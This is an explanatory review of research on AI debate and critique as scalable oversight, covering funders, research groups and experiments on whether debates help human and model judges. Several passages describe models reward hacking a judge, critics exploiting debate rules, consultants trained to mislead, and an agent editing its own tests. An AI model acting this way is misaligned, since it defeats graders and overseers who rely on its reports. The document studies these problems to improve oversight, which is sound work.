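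UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (30 July 2025) introduced a fund for outside research that began with more than £15 million. The UK government invited partners to contribute research grants, cloud computing or venture capital for start-ups. By 2026, former members of the team were describing it as a £30 million project. AISI did not specify how much goes to debate, but the amount is much smaller than either figure. The fund also covers AI control and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

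Irving had left AISI by 29 June 2026, when Reed interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. He said he left because it was better for his partner to be back in the United States. Jacob Pfau, another of the safety case's four authors, and other members of the alignment team left to join him in a new organisation. AISI lost several of the people behind its debate agenda about a year after publishing it. Nothing in the interview or the new organisation's launch announcement suggests that AISI had lost interest in debate.

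### Resolution and the smaller groups

The new organisation is Resolution, a nonprofit in Berkeley that launched under the name Sequent. Its founders came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They hope to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the philanthropic funder has committed $108 million and will provide another $52 million if hiring goes well and Resolution needs the computing power.

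This is far more money than any known debate project has had, but debate is only part of Resolution's work on scalable oversight, which is one of several research areas. Resolution has since added a team for agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents that reason about themselves and the world. The founders expect some of these areas to supply what debate lacks. They point out that proving honesty is the best strategy is of little use if ordinary training never arrives at that strategy. They hope a better theory of learning will show when it does.

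The founders considered joining a developer, which would have let them use its models and see how it trains them. They decided against it partly because, if they discovered that alignment is very hard, they could say so more loudly from outside. They also think that safety research at the large companies has shrunk to a few mostly experimental projects, and that new arrivals are drawn into urgent work on current models. Irving says the companies do hardly any theory because for decades experiments worked and theory wasn't needed. He plans for Resolution to show, by proof or in a small experiment, that one training method fails where another succeeds, and then to ask developers to try the better one on their own systems.

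Irving remains more hopeful than some of his critics. In August 2026, at a conference on alignment theory, he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of extinction from AI. In *Transcript*, edited by gustaf (2026), Yudkowsky suggests that current human institutions cannot align superintelligence, and Irving signals strong disagreement.

Arcadia Alignment has a narrower focus. Its scalable oversight team wants to build an open, experimental science of debate training. The team worries that on questions that are hard to verify, models will become convincing faster than they become accurate. Its first result, *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters and weaker open models as judges. The researchers used best-of-N sampling in place of training so that they could compare debate rules before anyone paid for a training run,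 and so that they could test closed models whose weights they can't change. The team expects developers to train against methods like debate more and more and is preparing for that, though such use has not yet been documented.

Other work has come from MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* discusses a project there in which Lennie Wells and a collaborator who goes by joanv trained a proposer and a critic through self-play. As at DeepMind, the critics learned to exploit the rules.

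Small groups can find problems like this but may lack the means to solve them. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael, who had worked on the NYU studies, said that the next steps might need many more people and much more computing power, and suggested that organisations with plenty of both would be best placed to take them. The large developers fit that description, but the founders of Resolution decided not to work there.

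### How close did the work come to released models?

OpenAI's experiments with people produced no trained debater model, so there was nothing to pass on to a product team. Anthropic came much closer. Radhakrishnan trained fine-tuned versions of Claude 2 to debate using reinforcement learning. At first he added a reward from a preference model, the type of grader used in RLHF, but then found that the judge's verdict was enough. He thanked Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, and Yuntao Bai, the first author of the Constitutional AI paper, for help and comments, so people who could have brought debate into production knew about it. But the work covered only one reading task, with 1,586 training questions, and Radhakrishnan said that more tasks would make him much more confident in the results.

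DeepMind's 2026 experiment was in one respect closer still to frontier training, since a product model of the same class could in principle train on the same reward. But a research team did the work, and its published account mentions no plan to apply debate to a model that Google will release. AISI, Resolution and Arcadia Alignment all work outside the companies and depend on developers to adopt their findings.

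Irving believes that developers have already adopted something simpler than debate. He thinks that since OpenAI's o1 they have trained models on fuzzy tasks partly by having a model judge the results, though he says he doesn't know this for certain because he wasn't working at a developer then. If he is right, the companies adopted the 2018 proposal's idea of using AI to help supervise AI, but not its use of a second AI to argue against the first.

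Senior people at Anthropic and OpenAI know about debate, so unfamiliarity can't explain its absence from training. Amodei runs Anthropic, and *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) notes that Christiano has recently joined OpenAI's board. In Patel's summary of their conversation, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. A developer that agrees with him about the next few generations can postpone debate and work on the graders it already has.

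## Did debate help judges reach the right answer?

Training models to debate is expensive, so researchers first checked whether judges decide better after reading a debate. In a typical experiment, people or models argue for two answers to a question, one right and one wrong, and the researchers count how often the judge picks the right one, which would be 50% of the time by guessing. The researchers did not train the debaters by reinforcement learning in these experiments. Debate usually helped when the debaters knew something the judge couldn't look up, but it helped little or not at all when the judge could see the same material as the debaters.

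### Judges who could look at the passage

The earliest of these experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) used 2,944 short arguments by 14 freelance writers about 112 passages. Half of the arguments were for wrong answers, and each came with one to three extracts from the passage. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with each passage, too little time to read it. Some saw only the passage, some also saw the extracts, and some also saw both the extracts and the arguments.

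The workers did worst with the passage alone and best when they also had the extracts. Adding the arguments didn't help them further, so the writers helped by pointing to the right lines in the story, not by arguing about them. But the writers had written their arguments independently, and nobody could answer a misleading one.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They picked the best 16 of 32 judges in a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement, again with access to the passage. The judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with opening arguments, and 72.2% with both opening arguments and rebuttals. These differences were too small to distinguish from chance. When the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain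 if unsure, judges with and without arguments made about the same number of mistakes.

One question shows why a rebuttal may not settle a dispute. It was about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer was to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was to deliver them to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship pleads with a passenger not to hurt himself. The honest side replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This was decisive if true, but no extract can prove that something is absent from a story, and the judge had only five minutes to check.

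### Judges who could not

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could not read the passage themselves. The New York University study employed members of the university's debating team, and its 19 participants took turns debating and judging some of the hardest QuALITY questions. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue.

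The scoring encouraged judges to report their uncertainty honestly and not extend debates needlessly. A judge who put probability p on the right answer scored log₂(p), minus 0.05 for each time they extended the debate. A judge who ended at 80% on the right answer after two extensions scored −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42, while one who stopped immediately at 50% scored −1.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one person argued for a randomly assigned answer while the judge asked questions. The consultant could write twice as much per round, so the judge received a similar amount of text. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If debate made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds to the consultancies' 4.0. The comparison wasn't fully controlled, because the team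 began collecting debates in February 2023 and only developed the consultancy baseline in June.

The judges' mistakes suggest that debate between people could have done even better. In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In a third of the wrongly judged debates, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing which side they favored, leaving no chance for a reply.

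When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Human judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 kept repeating itself, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for people. It was also unconvincing as a consultant when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

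Three months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) repeated the test with GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the debater generated 16 candidate arguments and another model picked the most persuasive (best-of-N sampling). Each debate lasted three rounds and had a 900-word limit in total. The test sets contained 400 questions for model judges and 153 for human judges. The researchers recruited 30 human judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and gave good explanations.

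| Debaters and judges | Judge alone, no passage | Consultancy | Debate | With the full passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judged by people, Michael and colleagues | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4 judged by people, Michael and colleagues | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo judged by models, Khan and colleagues | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
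| GPT-4-Turbo judged by people, Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were by changing the model and the number of candidate arguments. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because they improved more at arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one, while more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Of the findings from this period, this one bears most directly on training, which would also push models to become more persuasive. It suggests that such training would help the judge if the model had an opponent and hurt the judge if it didn't. But choosing the best of 16 arguments selects for persuasiveness only mildly compared with a long training run, and the models used have long been superseded.

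### What hiding the passage does to the result

In the New York debates, judges hadn't seen the story, and their opening estimate was between 45% and 55% nine times out of ten. Comparing their accuracy after a debate with that of an uninformed judge therefore measures the combined benefit of seeing parts of the text and hearing two sides argue about it. Suppose the question is why a pilot turned back, and one debater quotes the sentence in which he notices that the fuel is gone. The judge now knows the answer, but a search tool that found the same sentence would have been just as useful.

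As the table shows, debate raised the accuracy of Khan and colleagues' model judges from 48% to 76%, but reading the passage would have raised it to 92.5%. Debate thus recovered about three-fifths of the accuracy the judges lost when the researchers hid the text. Showing judges the passage is better than debate whenever that is possible.

Access to quotations doesn't explain the whole effect. In the New York study, judges did worse with human consultants than with human debaters, even though the consultants quoted more per round and had revealed 5.8% of the story on average by the end, compared with 3.5% in debates. In about half of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, a dishonest consultant had withheld the key evidence, which an opponent would have had every reason to quote. This benefit of having two sides depends on there being evidence that the judge can't see.

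Michael acknowledged in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that his team's result came from a single domain. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate in nine. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated 128 questions from each, and the judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B. Several of these researchers later took part in Google DeepMind's 2026 training experiment.

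In three of the tasks, the judge could not see an article that the debaters could, as in the earlier work. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so a weaker judge's only disadvantage was being less capable. This is closer to the long-term worry that supervisors of AI systems may have all the relevant documents and still not understand them.

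On the tasks with a hidden article, judges who read a debate again outperformed judges who answered without help, but not judges who had the article. On the other tasks, a judge weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from reading a debate, even when it was capable enough to follow one. Giving the judge worked examples or asking it to reason step by step made little difference. Best-of-N sampling didn't help much either, although Khan and colleagues had found that it helped on hidden passages. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were stronger, but the effect was smaller than in earlier studies.

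Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic. They suspected that the judges were at a disadvantage because developers tune models to answer questions directly and seldom to weigh two opposing arguments, so practice at judging might help. They also noted that the theory predicts good results only after debaters have trained against the judge, which theirs had not. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael tried such training later the same year.

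The kind of task that more closely resembles post-training depends on what the developer is grading. If a model writes a proof or a short program, the grader can read all of it, so the tasks with nothing hidden are the better guide. An agent's record can be too long for the grader to read in full. A critic that quotes the one step where the agent edited its own tests would then do much the same job as a debater quoting from a hidden story. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found more generally that debate helps only when the debaters can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can.

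### A baseline that has to lie half the time

Debate beat consultancy on all nine of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, but consultancy is a weak baseline. The researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%, however much the consultant knows. An ordinary assistant gives the answer it thinks is right. If it is right 90% of the time, a judge who always believes it scores 90%.

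In the New York figures, debate's advantage in accuracy could disappear if consultants were allowed to choose their answers. Judges of human consultants were right 74% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the consultant was lying. If half the consultants were lying, the judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. If consultants instead chose their answers, and chose correctly nine times out of ten, judges who reacted as before would be right 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 85%, of the time. That would match the 84% they achieved with debate, although they would be no better at spotting a false answer. The calculation is rough, because a consultant who sincerely believes a wrong answer may be more convincing than one who has to defend it, and debates would also change if the debaters could choose their sides.

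Michael and colleagues deliberately chose the harsh baseline. They describe consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the model has learned to mislead whenever it can get away with it. The even split also makes consultancy comparable with debate, where one of the two sides is always wrong. This is a sensible way to study a dishonest model, but it exaggerates how much debate would help supervise a model that usually tries to give the right answer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. They say strong evidence for debate would be a clear win over a judge working alone, and they didn't find one across their tasks.

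In other versions of the experiment, the model chose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, the judge believed the consultant equally often whether it was right or wrong, so a reward based on the judge's verdicts would reinforce mistakes as strongly as correct answers. In open debate, one debater argued for the answer it chose and an opponent argued for the other. The judge sided with the first debater less often than it had with the consultant. The judge was slightly less accurate when the first debater was right, and much more accurate when that debater was wrong.

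This is better evidence for debate as a source of reward than the comparison of average accuracies. Suppose that, without an opponent, the judge approves 80% of the model's answers, right or wrong. An opponent reduces this to 75% for right answers and 50% for wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, the judge's average accuracy falls from 74% to 72.5%. But right answers now earn more reward than wrong ones, instead of the same amount, so training can favor them. These numbers are invented, but Kenton and colleagues observed the same pattern. Debate could therefore improve the reward even in an experiment where it seemed to make the judge slightly less accurate.

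### Judges who already have an opinion

Supervisors will often have an opinion about the question they are judging, and it may be wrong, whereas nobody has firm views about a science fiction story they haven't read. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recorded each judge's belief before and after the debate. They used much newer models than the earlier experiments did.

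The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned such flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then concluded that the idea wasn't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The honest side pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. The other side replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. The judges had no verified quotations, and the researchers told the human judges not to look anything up.

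Each human judge read one debate or questioned one consultant. About half of the judges in the debate group held a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

Among the 92 people who read a debate about the statement they had judged, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Nineteen people changed from the wrong statement to the right one, and four changed the other way. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 changing to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, nevertheless rose more after a consultancy (from 57 to 73) than after a debate (from 58 to 68).

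Debate moved people toward the right answer but didn't make them reliable. With 92 people, the final figure of 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so it isn't clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started 10 points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Combining judges' answers helped somewhat. When the researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took the majority view, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

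The researchers then gave the debates to model judges. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after the debate. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

| Judge | With its own beliefs | With a belief supplied by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% → 90.40%* | 51.51% → 52.52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% → 95.96% | 52.52% → 53.79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% → 91.33% | 50.25% → 60.10%* |
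| GPT-4o | 86.36% → 84.85% | 53.79% → 60.86%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% → 78.95% | 52.27% → 50.75% |

When judges used their own beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate over 190 judgements, but the drop was not quite statistically significant (p = .068). Its accuracy also fell after a consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so it may have struggled with persuasive text in general. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing.

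These changes are large for a grader. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 made about a third fewer mistakes and Claude Sonnet 4 made about 40% more. A developer couldn't have known which judge would benefit without testing both on questions with known answers, and such questions are hard to find for fuzzy tasks.

Most of the models knew the right statement from the start, so the researchers also tried to recreate the human situation. They gave each model either a true or a false belief about the general topic in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o then improved significantly, by about 10 and 7 points. Debate did help some of the weaker models, so the paper's title is too sweeping. But Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and only 8.1% afterwards. This is hard to interpret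 because the prompt asked judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that ignored a good argument may have been following the first instruction.

Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. Few people know much about supersonic aviation policy, for example, while the models' training data probably included the relevant facts. This would also explain why the gains were large on questions about passages hidden from the judge and small elsewhere.

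They also suggest, more tentatively, that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not by too much. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn from it, and Gemma too weak to follow the arguments. This explanation fits the results less well, because GPT-5.2 is stronger than Claude Sonnet 4 and still benefited. The human judges also benefited, though they were probably the furthest behind the debaters on these topics.

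The results for people matter less to a developer than those for models, because human verdicts are too slow and expensive to supply most of the reward. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 training a model to predict those verdicts, but it would learn the judges' prejudices along with their good sense. In the October study, people who began with a false belief about the topic chose the right statement 20% of the time before the debate and 44% of the time after it. Debate helped them more than anyone else, but a model trained on their verdicts would still learn to choose the wrong statement more often than not.

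## Does debate beat a single model grader or a single critique?

Developers already use models to grade answers on fuzzy tasks. To be worth adopting, debate has to give better rewards than such a grader does, either alone or with cheaper help. The experiments with hidden passages don't settle whether it does, because a developer can usually show its grader whatever the model saw. On tasks where nothing was hidden, Kenton and colleagues got mixed results in 2024.

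Elasky and colleagues compared four graders, from the simplest to full debate:

- the judge reads the problem and the proposer's answer
- the judge also reads the proposer's defence of the answer
- the judge reads the answer and one critique by another model
- the judge reads the answer, the critique and two rounds of argument from both sides

In the simplest version, a single model grades the answer, as in ordinary RLAIF. Adding a defence of the answer makes this consultancy, except that the consultant chooses which answer to defend. OpenAI's CriticGPT gave human graders a single critique.

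### Five pairs of models

The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. In each of five pairs of models, the stronger model both proposed an answer and critiqued it, and the weaker one judged. As critic, the stronger model could agree or disagree with the answer.

They scored the judges with macro-F1, which penalises a judge for approving everything. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. Each is 2c / (2c + e), where c is the number of right answers the judge approved, or wrong answers it rejected, and e is the total number of mistakes it made across all answers. If 74 of 100 answers are right, a judge that approves all of them is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.43, because it scores zero on wrong answers.

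Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). The table gives macro-F1 for all three kinds of task, with the stronger model of each pair first.

| Task and models | Answer only | Answer and defence | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
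| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On code and logic, debate beat consultancy by 0.14 to 0.16 macro-F1 in three of the five pairs. In one of the three, the larger Qwen pair, the lead fell to 0.07 when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. The other two pairs showed no benefit, though the experiment could have missed a gain of 0.03 to 0.05.

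The mathematics results show why the choice of baseline matters. With gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by 6 points, but the judge did just as well when it read only the answer. Reading the proposer's defence had made the judge worse, and debate only reversed that effect. A developer can avoid the problem by not showing the judge the defence. Full debate beat the simplest grader by about 5 points or more in four of the eight rows and trailed it by 5 points in the last row.

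Debate's gains on code and logic came mostly from the judge approving fewer wrong answers. With the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge approved 16 wrong answers per 100 problems after a consultancy and about 9 after a debate. It rejected 3 or 4 right answers in both cases. For training, approving fewer wrong answers is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, because approving a wrong answer rewards the reasoning that produced it.

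A commenter on the post worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, since it can score one guessing judge above another just for approving less often. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures. Debate still beat consultancy by 11 points in both logic pairs and by 8 points with the larger Qwen pair on code, so the choice of metric doesn't explain the gain.

### When does a critique help?

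Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

Debate can fail even when the stronger model is better at checking answers than at producing them. In all five pairs, the stronger model solved 60–74% of the problems but, as a critic, judged 76–91% of answers correctly. In the two pairs where debate failed, the weaker judge was already about as accurate as the critic, so it had little to gain from the critic's opinion.

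One programming problem shows what the researchers mean by checking. It asked for a tree with n nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. That total is always at least 2n − 1, but the proposer's program only ruled out totals below n. When the judge saw only the answer, it reran the examples in the problem and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tested three nodes and a total of 3, saw that the program would build a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

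In the other problem, the program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right answer was 1. The critic identified this input but misstated the program's output. The gpt-oss judge then wrote, incorrectly, that the code handled 0 as a special case, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

To measure how common this was, the researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge had done its own checking. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking 67% of the time if it read only the answer and 16% of the time if it also read a critique. For the smallest Qwen judge, the share fell from 61% to 25%. The judges in the three successful pairs checked at least 78% of the time in every format. No person verified Claude's labels, so the size of these drops is more informative than the exact percentages.

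Even the successful judges may have added little to the critiques they read. With a critique, their macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's. In the later post, Elasky and colleagues report that the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall (roughly, the share of cases it got right) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that difference must come from harder questions, since those are the ones a critic gets wrong. But the researchers suspect that the judges largely accepted the critic's opinion without checking it, although their prompts told them to check for themselves.

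If so, a developer could drop the judge, use the critic's verdict directly, and get nearly the same reward. The safety argument for keeping a weaker judge is that the developer trusts it more than the critic, but a judge that copies the critic offers no protection if the critic is dishonest.

The researchers call the two conditions a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. Both conditions held in the same three pairs and failed in the same two, so the data aren't enough to tell whether each is necessary. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, so general ability might explain the result just as well. The critic and judge always came from the same model family, so they may have shared blind spots. A critic from another developer might catch different mistakes.

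### One critique, or a better judge?

The later rounds had no measurable effect on accuracy. In the three successful pairs on code and logic, the judge gave the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate on 94–99% of problems. The proposer's reply is meant to counter false objections, but these critics seldom made them. They wrongly rejected fewer than 2% of the logic answers and 3–11% of the programs. A critic trained to win would have more incentive to invent flaws, so replies might matter more. Elasky and colleagues therefore limit their finding to grading without training.

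The table shows macro-F1 for Qwen3.5-122B's answers to the programming problems, first with the original judge and then with a stronger judge of the same size as the proposer. The costs are for the original judge and exclude the cost of writing the answer.

| What the judge reads | Qwen3.5-35B judge | Qwen3.5-122B judge | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.661 | 0.801 | 1.6 cents |
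| Answer and defence | 0.692 | 0.805 | 3.5 cents |
| Answer and one critique | 0.846 | 0.847 | 2.1 cents |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 | 5.9 cents |

With the stronger judge, debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14 points to about 3. With a simpler prompt as well, the lead was 2 points, which could be chance. A single critique did better, still adding 5 or 6 points to the stronger judge's score with the answer alone. Adding more text without a critic did not help as much. With two consultants instead of one, the original judge improved by only 2 points, which could also be chance, and the smallest Qwen judge got worse.

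On these figures, a developer should add one critique before it considers a full debate, because a critique costs about a third as much and the judge does no worse. Using a stronger judge also gives most of the benefit of debate, and a developer can always use a second copy of the model it is training as the judge. But the copy may share the model's blind spots, and if the model has learned to deceive, the copy has too. A weaker judge from an earlier generation is useful mainly against that danger, which these experiments did not test.

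The commenter on the post also questioned whether the experiment tested debate at all, calling the format "a scaffolded grader", or a grader with extra steps around it. In the 2018 game, one side's gain is the other's loss, but in this version the critic and the proposer both win if the critic endorses an answer that the judge accepts. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format isn't adversarial and said they want to train models with both kinds of reward.

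Letting the critic say that an answer is right was a reasonable choice, because a critic that has to object to every answer gives the judge less information. But with this design, the experiment shows only that a weak judge benefits from the opinion of a better-informed model. The argument for debate is that opposing incentives keep such opinions useful during training, when models learn to say whatever the judge rewards.

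### Selecting answers that survive criticism

Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment came closer to testing this. They used best-of-N sampling to select the answers a judge rated highest, then checked whether those answers were right. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the probability that each solution was correct. This took about 52,500 calls to Claude per question and cost about $500, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions.

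The researchers first score each solution by the judge's verdict after a critique, then favour the solutions with the highest scores. Suppose that without critiques, the judge gives a wrong solution 0.9 and a right one 0.8, so selection favours the wrong one. If critiques lower these scores to 0.3 and 0.7, selection favours the right one. The researchers also optimise the critic by giving more weight to the critiques that lower the score most.

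The effect of selection can be calculated without drawing new samples. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom among N solutions, and the best of n random draws wins, it is selected with probability (r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n. With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top one has an 18% chance, compared with 2% for a random pick. Even this mild selection exposed weaknesses in the judge.

The questions came from programming contests, an earlier set of ARC-AGI puzzles, and mathematical theorems to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. When the researchers optimised solutions against the judge alone, accuracy on the puzzles rose by about 20 points. On the programming questions, the judge approved more solutions but fewer of them were right, a small-scale case of reward hacking. Adding a critic prevented this. The critic also improved the Lean results, but a further round of rebuttal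 reduced accuracy on those problems.

On average, there was no detectable difference between an ordinary prompted critic and one selected for persuading the judge. The uncertainty was large because stronger selection puts most of the weight on a few critiques. Some questions were also nearly solved once a critic was present, so a better critic had little room to improve the results. Arcadia Alignment treats whether optimising the critic helps as an open question.

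Stronger selection did help on five of the ten programming questions, mainly by finding critiques with a numerical counterexample. One question was about a random walk that starts at the centre of a tree and continues until it has visited every node. The proposer's formula gave an average of 6 steps for a centre with two one-node branches. The weaker critique also got 6 and concluded that the formula happened to be right in this case. The selected critique gave 4 as the answer, and the judge's confidence in the solution fell to zero.

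The formula was wrong, but the critique was wrong too. The walk takes one step to reach the first outer node and an average of four more to reach the second, so the right answer is 5. The judge reached the correct verdict because of a false calculation. A reward based on that verdict would have reinforced the critic's mistake.

To test whether the critic helped only by giving the system more text to work with, the researchers let the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal together. Debate still did better on the programming questions and the puzzles. Extra thinking did better on Lean proofs, so a developer with proof tasks like these would get more from letting its model think longer.

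A follow-up comment on the study separates two effects of using many critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques reduced noise and helped a lot. Favouring the most damaging critiques added almost nothing, except on the programming questions when there was also a rebuttal. Most of the benefit attributed to debate may therefore come from averaging the judge's scores over several critiques, which doesn't require the players to compete.

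Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion from preliminary training runs. Critics that didn't learn during training gave results no better than ordinary RLAIF, so the researchers think the critic has to train alongside the proposer. The two findings may be compatible. A proposer that meets the same critic over many training steps can learn which mistakes the critic misses, but it has no chance to learn this when the task is only to pick the best of ten finished solutions. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that optimising the critic may start to matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit the prompted critic. If so, short experiments can miss the weakness of a fixed critic.

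### The demonstration problem

All of these experiments used tasks with known answers, so a developer could use those answers as the reward (RLVR) instead of debate. RLVR worked best in the mathematics training by Kenton and colleagues, where the model reached 77.3% accuracy with RLVR, 74.7% with debate and 72.6% with a single model grader.

On fuzzy tasks, where RLVR isn't available, the gain from debate is hard to measure. Suppose a developer trains one model to write research plans using debate and another using a single grader. To compare them, it needs a reliable way to judge research plans. If it had one that was practical to run throughout training, it could have used that as the reward. It can't rely on the judge from training, because the models may have learned to fool it.

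Researchers can try to argue from checkable tasks to fuzzy ones. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), when a model trains on a checkable substitute for a fuzzy task, such an argument requires that doing well on the substitute reliably indicates doing well on the real task, and that this remains true in deployment. The paper considers it unclear whether debate works for research tasks that are hard to supervise. One reason to doubt that programming results carry over is that a single failing input proves a program wrong, while an objection to a research plan is usually a matter of degree, and the judge has nothing to run.

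Elasky and colleagues hope a critic could still point to something definite, such as an experiment's hidden confounder (another factor that could explain the result). This is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

Tasks with checkable answers are also becoming too easy to show differences between graders. If a model already gets 98 of 100 problems right, training with a perfect reward can add only 2 points. Elasky and colleagues abandoned four benchmarks because they were saturated in this way. Arcadia Alignment kept only questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly between 5% and 60% of the time. Researchers can also weaken the model, for example by limiting how long it may reason, but a developer then learns less about its own models from the result.

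Wrong answer keys can also make debate look worse than it is. Elasky and colleagues had earlier tried BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. After a debate, the judge approved 90% of the solutions that failed the tests, compared with 30% when it read only the answer. The researchers traced this to faulty tasks. One task required a value for each day in a range, including both end dates, which makes ten values for 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote correct programs, the judge approved them, and the benchmark counted the approval as a mistake. An automated review flagged 646 of the tasks, or 57%, as having at least one problem.

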